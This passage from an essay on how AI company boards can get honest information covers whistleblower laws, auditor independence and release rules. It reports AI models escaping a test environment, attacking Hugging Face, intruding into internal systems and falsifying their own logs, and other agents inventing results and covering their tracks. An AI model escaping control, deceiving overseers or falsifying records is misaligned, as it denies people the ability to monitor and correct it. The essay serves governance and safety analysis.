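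Evidence on what happens to whistleblowers is less encouraging. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became known, the employee was fired, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different responsibilities. Most of these people had gone outside the company, so the figure may overstate the danger of telling a director, but an employee deciding whether to speak probably won't draw that distinction.

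### California's law

California's SB 53 gives AI company boards a legal right to hear from employees outside management's own reports. According to the text on FindLaw, a large developer must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's transparency rules, which include following its own safety framework. The company must send monthly updates to the person who complained, and it must share the complaints and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

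If a complaint accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share it does not extend to that person. Without this exception, the chief executive would have a right to read complaints about their own conduct. As written, though, the exception does not clearly forbid anyone from sharing the complaint with the accused person.

SB 53 calls for sharing the complaints themselves, not just a summary. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, calls the quarterly updates to the board the most important feature of the reporting channel and says they ensure the board has an accurate overview of employees' concerns. That seems too optimistic, since the board will hear only from employees who trust the channel enough to use it.

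Quarterly reports can also come too late. If an employee complains two weeks before a release, there is only about a 15% chance that a report will be due before the release. The law allows a company to send urgent complaints to directors the same day but doesn't require it.

LawAI identifies several other weaknesses:

- The law does not define a "reasonable" channel, so a company could have its own lawyers run it, or an executive whom the complaints might concern.
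- It does not forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous complainant, which is easier when few people can use the channel.
- A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, although companies often use them for safety tests.
- The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. Large developers have revenues above $500 million.

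A lawsuit by the employee is more likely to deter retaliation than the fine is. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel and needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation, so someone who reports a vague but honest worry could use the channel properly and still lose the case.

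### Other laws and the companies' own policies

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could add to these state laws or override them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and which was still a bill in August 2026. The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken a law, and it does not have California's threshold of 50 casualties. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and extended them to contractors. That month, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*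 (2026) reported on a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, it could suspend California's quarterly reports to directors.

The European Union comes closest to Schuett's proposals. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks companies to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board or another independent body that the company's handling of severe risks is adequate. It also asks them to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against people who take concerns to the authorities. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered breaches of that act. The code does not say that only the board may dismiss the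 head of audit, so a company could comply by assigning someone whose career still depends on the chief executive.

The companies also have their own policies. In October 2024, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy that offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. This followed a dispute over agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticized the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign one, and that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Their requests included a verifiably anonymous way to reach their companies' boards.

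A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since revised, let staff anonymously report breaches to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who would regularly update the board on serious cases. Complaints about the officer could go to a director. In 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan knows the technology far better than a hired compliance officer would, but he is also one of the seven founders who jointly hold the special voting share. In Krishna and Morgan's terms, a board that hears from Dario Amodei and then from Kaplan may well be consulting two experts who lean the same way.

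### OpenAI's employee warnings in 2026

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had a hotline, a policy against retaliation and a legal duty to report complaints to its directors. At least two employees had already seen part of the problem. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* story reprinted by Business Standard, reports that they emailed top executives months earlier to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

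The executives answered the warning and gave a reason, so the headline is not quite right that they ignored it. They may have had other information that made the risk look small. But the reason they gave was the release date, and the theory predicts that executives and a cautious board will disagree about release dates. There was a second sender, but the warning went to the people whose decision it questioned, and they had no evident obligation to pass it on.

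SB 53 might not have changed that. Its quarterly reporting duty applies to complaints made through the anonymous channel, and these employees wrote emails. A simple fix would be to require executives to send the board any written safety warning they overrule, along with their reply. The board would then see the cases it most needs to see, where staff and executives disagreed.

The people who assess catastrophic risks at OpenAI also report to management. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.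 Placing risk experts close to the engineers may well help them find problems sooner, but on either account nobody in this chain appears to report to the board, so the company's risk function lacks the independence that Schuett recommends.

### The October dismissals

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of clear violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not publish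 details of the alleged misconduct.

The three gave their own versions in posts and in the letter they sent to the Safety and Security Committee:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and says OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with it. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says that the IT department failed to remove it when asked. After opening a sensitive message by accident, she says, she reported it to the executive within minutes.
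- Balesni was working on an agreement among companies to keep models' written reasoning readable. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, report his claim that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations.

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that they followed OpenAI's existing norms while the company was still writing its policies for the investigation. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups and to keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company. In November, OpenAI announced four such evaluators, including METR.

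The public evidence does not show who is right. The company has to protect its secrets, may have legal reasons not to publish details of a personnel case, and could have found violations that the letter omits. The researchers' accounts are specific, but the researchers have an obvious interest in how the dispute is seen. The letter describes the three contacting outsiders and senior colleagues in the course of their work rather than making a formal complaint, so they were not classic whistleblowers. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to METR.

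A dismissal has the same effect on the board's information whether it was justified or retaliatory, because employees who cannot tell the difference will be more careful. In the routine example, if dismissals reduce the share of hidden results that reach the board from 60% to 10%, this leaves the board worse off by 0.10 per model. OpenAI could limit this loss by letting the committee examine the evidence and say publicly whether it agrees. An anxious employee has little reason to believe management's own assurance that safety concerns played no part, because a company that had retaliated would say the same.

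Earlier cases probably make employees more suspicious. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

In an older case, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he received "an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. The memo was about protecting OpenAI's secrets from espionage. Woo and Palazzolo reported in 2024 that OpenAI had dismissed him for allegedly leaking information. The company told *The New York Times* that year that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that it had informed the board of the security incident in question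 before he joined.

### What reached OpenAI's board

According to public accounts, top executives received the two employees' emails. No public evidence shows whether any director saw them before the attack, or whether the committee received a quarterly report under SB 53 that mentioned monitoring. Boards rarely publish what they receive, so this lack of evidence does not show that executives hid the warnings.

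The record of direct contact between staff and directors is a little better. According to the letter, Balesni did his work on readable reasoning "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives. If so, at least one safety researcher was talking to directors about a serious risk shortly before he lost his job. This doesn't show that the conversations caused his dismissal, and OpenAI denies that any safety concern was the cause. The researchers also addressed the letter to the committee, so it has had their side of the dispute directly from them since October.

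The committee can find out more than the public can. The memorandum with California's attorney general gives the Foundation reasonable access to the company's staff, so Kolter and Christiano could interview the two employees who sent the emails, read the executives' replies and ask how many other warnings had ended the same way. But those employees may not be candid while management, rather than the committee, decides whether they keep their jobs.

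## Auditors chosen by the board and evaluators chosen by the company

An outside auditor may need the chief executive's goodwill to win the next contract, though unlike an employee, the auditor does not need it to keep a job. Whoever chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may examine therefore has a lot of control over what the board learns. If executives do all three, the audit may be little better than a test they designed themselves.

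### What a board-chosen auditor is worth

Suppose the board picks its own auditor for the high-risk model, which has a 40% chance of being unsafe. The auditor clears every safe model and catches 90% of unsafe ones. Out of 100 such models, 60 safe ones and 4 unsafe ones pass. The chance that a passing model is unsafe is 4 in 64, or about 6%, well under the board's 20% limit. The board gains 60 from the safe releases and loses 16 from the unsafe ones, so its average gain is 0.44. Its average gain was 0 with the executive's preferred test from the Bayesian persuasion game. The executive's average gain falls only from 0.75 to 0.64.

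Executives who choose the auditor can win back that difference even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three honest firms offer audits that catch 90%, 75% and 62.5% of unsafe models. The executive would hire the third firm, because its audit passes 37.5% of unsafe models, the same share as the executive's best test. The board would be back at 0. Choosing one of the three firms at random would give the board 0.21 on average.

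Control over pay or scope can do similar damage even when the board has found the best firm. The table uses the earlier example in which an unsafe model is dangerous in just one of eight areas.

| What happens to the audit that catches 90% | Unsafe models that pass | Board's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the auditor examines and reports everything | 10% | 0.44 |
| The auditor hides one failure in five to keep the client | 28% | 0.15 |
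| Management rules two of the eight areas out of scope | 33% | 0.08 |
| Management rules three of the eight areas out of scope | 44% | 0 |

In the last row, a model that passes still has a 23% chance of being unsafe, so a board that understood the scope would refuse it. Directors who took the pass at face value would approve it and lose an average of 0.10 per model.

A board-chosen auditor can also be too strict. An auditor who also failed a tenth of the safe models would reduce the board's gain from 0.44 to 0.38, and one who is blamed only for disasters has some reason to be that strict. With the routine model, the auditor who catches 90% of unsafe models raises the board's gain from 0.50 to 0.86 but lowers the executive's from 1 to 0.91, so executives would resist this audit as they would any other check on a model the board already approves.

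### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and send the results to the state's regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

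The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. At 240 of them nothing changed. At the other 233, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in several ways at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool, so an unwelcome result could not cost the auditor money.
- Independent technical staff went back to some plants and repeated the measurements.
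- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

To check the audits, the researchers also had pollution measured independently at plants in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% did. Their reported readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the reformed one.

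Pollution at plants under the reformed system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Similarly, AI company executives who expect an honest audit have a reason to make a model safer beforehand, so the audit can improve the model as well as inform the board's decision about it.

The old audits would have been useless for a decision like the board's. The auditors reported 7% of plants in violation when the true figure was 59%, so they hid nearly nine violations in ten. In the release example, a pass would be worthless if the auditor hid more than about three failures in ten.

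The researchers changed several things at once, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from pay or rechecking. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. Two technicians with the same instrument should get about the same reading from a chimney, but specialists may disagree about what a model's behavior means. The lesson probably applies best to questions with a definite answer, such as whether monitoring was on during a test.

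### Who hires a company's financial auditor

American financial auditing once had a problem similar to Gujarat's. Arthur Andersen, the firm that approved Enron's accounts, earned about $25 million for auditing the company in 2000 and about $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 took the choice of auditor away from management. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors now appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, and the auditor reports directly to that committee. The law also bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It created a public body to inspect auditors' work, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the measurements.

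Researchers have tested the value of independent audit committees by studying warnings that a client may soon go out of business, which auditors are reluctant to issue. *Audit Committee Composition and Auditor Reporting* (Carcello and Neal, 2000) found that auditors of companies in financial trouble were less likely to issue this warning when more of the audit committee's members had ties to the company or its managers. A second study by Carcello and Neal, published in 2003, found that companies whose audit committees were more independent were less likely to dismiss auditors who had issued the warning.

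Both studies use data from before the 2002 law. Neither proves that the committees caused the difference, because a company that wants honest accounts may choose both independent directors and a tough auditor. The law also did not end management's influence over the choice of auditor. Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2015), in *Management Influence on Auditor Selection*, found that managers' ties to audit firms still helped to predict which firm got the job after 2002. If a committee picks from a shortlist drawn up by the finance department, it has what Aghion and Tirole would call formal authority, but the executives keep much of the real authority.

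Anthropic has had to follow the audit committee rule since its listing, but the rule covers only the company's accounts. No US law gives directors a similar duty to choose a safety auditor.

### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let three outside researchers study how the models had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three are unusually open about the terms of their work, so the paper shows in some detail how a company can shape an investigation even when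 it cooperates.

OpenAI commissioned the investigation from METR, and the two agreed to it on July 29, a day after METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, which is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the researchers estimated was worth about $400,000.

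Sources differ on the dates the researchers could examine. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives them as July 7 to July 13. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the records they reviewed were from July 7 or later, which probably explains the difference. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and July 13 because the final significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. The researchers found support for the end date but had no mandate to check the claim about the start date. The period excluded related incidents during training, going back to May, and the models' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

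The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last one. The agreement excluded how effective the safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, and how the company planned to prevent a repetition. Those are among the things a director would most want to know, because they concern management's performance more than the models' behavior.

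#### Late access to the evidence

The researchers could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. On the first visit, the company gave them about 80 transcripts of individual models at work and then about 200 more. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check by OpenAI indicated that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity.

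On August 3, the researchers proposed using a broader set of data, but said they could also continue with what they had if they described its limits. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying it would need much more time to gather the broader set. After the researchers pointed out the gap in a second draft, the company collected far more. On the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the researchers already had. It had selected them with a simple search similar to one the researchers had outlined. The researchers estimate that their final set covers a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

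The researchers discovered only on the third visit, from the additional data, that the models had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear cases in about 7% of the final set, all of them small and obvious experiments. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after two visits, its public findings would not have included the falsification.

The discovery is a problem for any board that relies on test logs. A log is hard evidence only if nobody can fake it, including, for capable models, the model being tested. An auditor may need to confirm that the logs come from a system the model could not access before drawing conclusions from them.

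#### Redactions and drafts

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The company limited direct quotations of the models' reasoning to 30, while the private version contained more than 100. It also commented on several drafts, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

In return, the researchers could open the report by stating whether OpenAI had cut anything important that the text did not mention. They wrote that it had not. This is a clever way to deal with the problem Dye described, in which readers cannot tell whether a company that says nothing is hiding something. Readers of this report still don't know what OpenAI removed, but people who have seen the cuts vouch that they do not affect the conclusions. An auditor's contract with a board could include the same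 right.

#### Relying on a model that took part

The transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Nearly all the rest were an unreleased model that the researchers could not run. OpenAI said its own staff could not run it either, because the company had shut it down and restricted access to it.

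GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that took the researchers some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the model whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues worry that its summaries made the models' deceptive behavior look more innocent than it was. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but could not rule it out. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

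Without AI, the researchers could not have finished anything similar in the time they had. They could have used another developer's model, but OpenAI would have had to send confidential records to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that, but its analysis would have been somewhat weaker. A board that chose its own auditor could at least insist on a second model as a check.

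### The case against the investigation and the case for it

Jackson and Ford give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders in, but they object that a company with a great deal at stake "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". Although they accept that there may have been legitimate reasons for the limits, they think the company that built the models should not set them. Cotra wrote after publication that the public should not have to rely on companies to share data voluntarily.

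OpenAI had practical reasons for much of what it did. Its own investigation was still going on, its staff were busy, and the transcripts contained trade secrets. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the truth, it would hardly have invited the researchers back twice or later supplied the data that revealed the falsified transcripts. Wijk and colleagues describe nine OpenAI researchers as forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

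Both views can be right, since the investigation went well largely because of decisions that OpenAI was free to make differently. In the release example, an executive with nothing to hide and one with a great deal to hide could both have offered the original terms: two days, a selected set of transcripts and a right to redact. The board would have learned very little from those terms alone. The company's later actions are better evidence of its good faith, but a board cannot count on similar actions next time.

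METR's July 28 proposal gives a standard for comparison. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the access METR thinks a full investigation needs.

| What METR asks for | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | One of the two main models, behind about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | A selected minority at first, then a little over 90% of the relevant activity |
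| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, since the origins of the behavior in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, plus time for writing |

METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can be useful because it provides basic facts sooner. The danger is that it replaces a full investigation. A director who heard that "independent experts have investigated the incident" could easily assume that the experts had looked at the safeguards.

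The researchers answered partly to OpenAI, which had an agreement with them and saw every draft, and partly to the public, for whom they published. No public evidence shows that OpenAI's directors chose them or set their questions. The Safety and Security Committee could still ask for the private version, invite the researchers to speak without management present, or commission a second investigation of the excluded topics. It would have to consider that OpenAI has since dismissed Korbak, METR's technical contact at the company, which might make other staff more guarded with outsiders.

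### An assessment of four companies at once

METR had tried a different approach two months before the attack, in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder, the report describes 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or covering their tracks.

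An assessment of several companies lets directors see whether their own company's problems are unusual, which they can seldom learn from management's papers. It also makes it harder for one company to bargain over the terms, since a refusal would stand out when three rivals have agreed. This is the unravelling argument applied to access, and it works only as long as most of the industry takes part.

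The report may also have been useful regardless of how candid any company was about its own models. A director who read in May that agents at leading companies had been escaping from test environments would have had good reason to ask OpenAI's managers which tests were running and who was watching them. Management's silence would then have looked more suspicious, as in Dye's model.

But participation was voluntary, and METR wrote for the public and the industry as a whole, with no duty to tell any particular board what it had found. A director would want to know how many of the 44 incidents happened at their own company and whether management already knew about them.

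### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, together with Elon Musk for SpaceX, signed an accord with President Trump. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company will adopt internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether those controls work. A committee of each company's board will then evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

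Sending the auditor's report to a board committee follows the theory's recommendation and goes further than anything in SB 53. But the accord is voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

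*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

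The order of these dates could matter because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the committees are due to meet. At a company without an active committee, the executives will probably choose the auditor. The auditors will also start work before the companies are required to have the standards the auditors will check, and the companies will write those standards themselves. This is close to the arrangement in Gujarat before the reform, although the plants there did not set their own pollution limits. A committee could fix much of this at its first meeting by deciding whether to keep the auditor, taking over the contract and approving the scope.

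Because the audit has no end date, executives have another way to keep a board uninformed. Directors who hear that the audit is still under way can't tell whether it is going badly or has hardly begun.

OpenAI says its November 16 agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible and considers all four assessors good choices, but objects that the agreements fall short of a stronger promise Altman made on September 12. Anthropic had pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

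For a board, the two promises differ mostly in scope. An assessor with a defined project sees the records the project requires. One with an employee's access can follow up something odd in a neighboring team's logs without asking permission, so management has much less control over what the assessor finds. Neither promise makes the assessors answerable to directors, but a committee could ask each assessor for a private report.

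### What the auditors would check

Financial auditors check a company's books against accounting rules the company did not write, but safety auditors have no agreed equivalent. If a safety auditor only confirms that a company follows its own standards, a company with lax standards can easily get a favorable report.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance to make audits comparable. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and have to take a good deal on trust. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. Knowing an audit's level would quickly give directors an idea of how much to rely on a favorable report. The Hugging Face investigation would probably rank near the bottom because of its short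 visits and negotiated data, despite the skill of the people who carried it out.

Common standards could also make it less useful to shop for a lenient auditor, since the three firms in the earlier example could no longer call very different tests by the same name. But standards take years to develop even in a settled field, and AI safety testing changes with every generation of models. A standard that lists particular tests would soon be out of date, and companies might train models to pass those tests. Rules about the audit itself should last longer. They could cover who hires the auditor, what the auditor may see, who receives the full report and whether anyone can edit it first.

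### Scarce expertise

Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of them work for the AI companies or used to. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to examine the models because of their complexity. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official who made a similar case for leaving the work to the companies. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models, but excuses a company that has searched for them and found none.

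The shortage limits some kinds of audit more than others. Working out why a model deceives its users takes rare skills. Other checks are closer to ordinary auditing, such as whether someone switched off a monitor, whether a test ran before or after the launch decision, or whether management's summary matches the log. Many of the failures in the OpenAI episodes, such as approvals that did not exist, were of this simpler kind. A board could hire an experienced audit firm for these questions and save the specialists for the rest.

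The Gujarat experiment is also somewhat encouraging, because the reform worked with the same auditors who had been producing false reports, once they had a reason to be accurate. A shortage of safety auditors may even make them more independent, because a capable evaluator whom six companies want to hire can lose one of them and still have work. But companies rushing to meet the December deadline might settle for auditors who know too little to challenge them.

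Another option is for rivals to evaluate one another's models, as Musk suggested in September for American and Chinese developers. Competitors have the expertise, and also the opposing bias that makes a second expert useful in Krishna and Morgan's model. But no company would willingly show its newest model to a rival, and companies that inspect each other regularly could agree to go easy on each other.

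### Secrecy

Companies have good reasons to withhold some evidence from outsiders. Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and a description of an attack can help someone repeat it. Evaluators' computers may also be less secure than the company's own.

These concerns are a better argument against publishing everything than against auditing. Directors already have a legal duty to protect the company's secrets, so an auditor who works for the board can give it all the findings without revealing them to anyone else. The Hugging Face researchers worked on OpenAI's premises, which kept the most sensitive records inside the company. A board could receive the full report while the public gets a shorter one with a statement about redactions.

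If only the board sees the full report, however, the public has to trust the directors. That may be reasonable for a committee such as Kolter's, which has the power to halt a release, but less so for a board whose members share the executives' interest in a launch. A public version also makes it harder for directors to ignore a bad report. Curi quotes Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, as saying that the companies' current disclosures are good but "only based on their goodwill".

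### Dependence on the company

An auditor who declines payment is still not fully independent, because the company controls the access the auditor needs. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work relies on good relationships with AI companies. During the investigation, they were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgment calls about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

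Personal ties are a further concern in such a small field. According to Curi, one of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, now an OpenAI Foundation director, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Researchers and companies also point out that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to evaluate their models. American rules for financial auditors would generally keep someone off an audit while their spouse was a director of the client. A similar rule for safety audits would exclude some of the field's best people, so a better compromise may be to disclose the tie and have someone else do the affected part of the work.

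Contract terms can greatly reduce an auditor's dependence on its client. Suppose reporting a failure gives an auditor an even chance of losing a client who would otherwise pay three more years of fees. Reporting it then costs the auditor a year and a half's fees on average. If someone rechecks one audit in ten, the penalty for hiding a failure has to exceed 15 years' fees before the auditor does better financially by reporting it. If the board instead guarantees the auditor a three-year contract at a fee that does not depend on the findings, a bad report no longer puts those fees at risk, and a modest penalty is enough. The auditor may still hope for a renewal, so it matters that the directors, rather than the executives, decide on it.

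Guaranteed access would serve the same purpose for evaluators who work without pay. A developer could promise METR a fixed number of days of access each year, on topics METR chooses, regardless of what METR published after its last visit.

OpenAI's directors could act without waiting for management to offer any of this. The Foundation already has a right of access to the business, and its stake gives it ample means to pay for an audit, so its committee could hire its own auditor. At Anthropic, the directors the Trust elected could seek a committee that chooses the safety auditor, as the audit committee chooses the financial one. Executives at both companies would still know the systems far better than the new auditor and could slow the work down, but they would no longer decide whether to rehire the auditor.

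## Commitments that can be checked: release rules, reporting deadlines and the power to halt

Even a good auditor can't inform the board in time if management brings the model to a vote before the audit is finished. The directors then have to decide whether to release the model without the audit's results. Executives plan their testing around what they expect the directors to do, so if a board always approves the release, executives will keep bringing it models before the audits are finished.

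### Why the board has to bind itself

Suppose again that conclusive test results exist half the time, this time for the routine model, which has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The directors announce that they will refuse any model without filed results. If executives go on testing as before, the board will release only the safe models that have a result. That is 45 in every 100, so the board's average gain is 0.45, compared with 0.50 if it approved everything.

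Among the 55 models that arrive without results, 45 are safe and 10 are unsafe, so releasing one is worth about 0.09 to the board on average. Even directors who sincerely said they would block such models will be tempted to make an exception each time. Executives can work this out too, so they don't believe the threat.

If executives believed that an untested model would never be released, they would test it. Testing would give them an expected payoff of 0.9 and not testing would give them nothing, so they would gain from running any test whose burden to them was less than 0.9.

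| Board's policy on routine models without results | Models with results | Board's average gain | Executive's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve them | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Refuse them, but executives expect exceptions and test as before | 50% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Refuse them under a rule that executives know is binding | 100% | 0.90, less the cost of testing | 0.90, less the cost of testing |

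The rule is hardest to keep when management can prove that it never ran the test. Management is then hiding nothing, the risk is still 10%, and releasing the model is worth 0.5 to the board. The directors have to block a release they expect to be worthwhile so that executives will test the next model.

A binding rule against releasing models without test results can also be a mistake. If some models can't be tested in a reasonable time, the rule blocks the safe ones among them. It is worthwhile only if it produces results for more than five in nine models. Above that same share, a board would treat missing results as strong evidence against a model even without a rule.

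A board can make some exceptions without removing the incentive to test, as long as executives can't predict them. If testing is worth 0.8 to an executive after subtracting 0.1 for the burden of the test, the executive will test even if the board approves almost 80% of untested models at random. Real boards, however, grant exceptions for the launches the company wants most, which executives can predict.

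A board can bind itself by putting the rule in a document that it can't amend alone. It can also give the decision to someone who would want to refuse. A director who puts the loss from an unsafe release above 9, rather than at 4, has an approval line below 10% and will turn down an untested routine model even without a rule. The power to halt could therefore work better than a resolution if it goes to directors who worry more than their colleagues, as Christiano may well do, and the others can't overrule them.

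### Letting executives decide within limits

Boards can also use what executives know by letting them make decisions instead of asking them for reports. Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, studied a superior who lets a better-informed subordinate choose from a range of permitted decisions. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) found that a superior usually does better by delegating a decision than by asking the subordinate for advice it can't verify, unless the two disagree a lot.

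In Crawford and Sobel's game, the board would choose release level *t* if it knew the facts, and the executive wants *t* + *b*. An executive who can decide without the board's approval chooses *t* + *b*. The release is then always too wide by *b*, but it reflects everything the executive knows.

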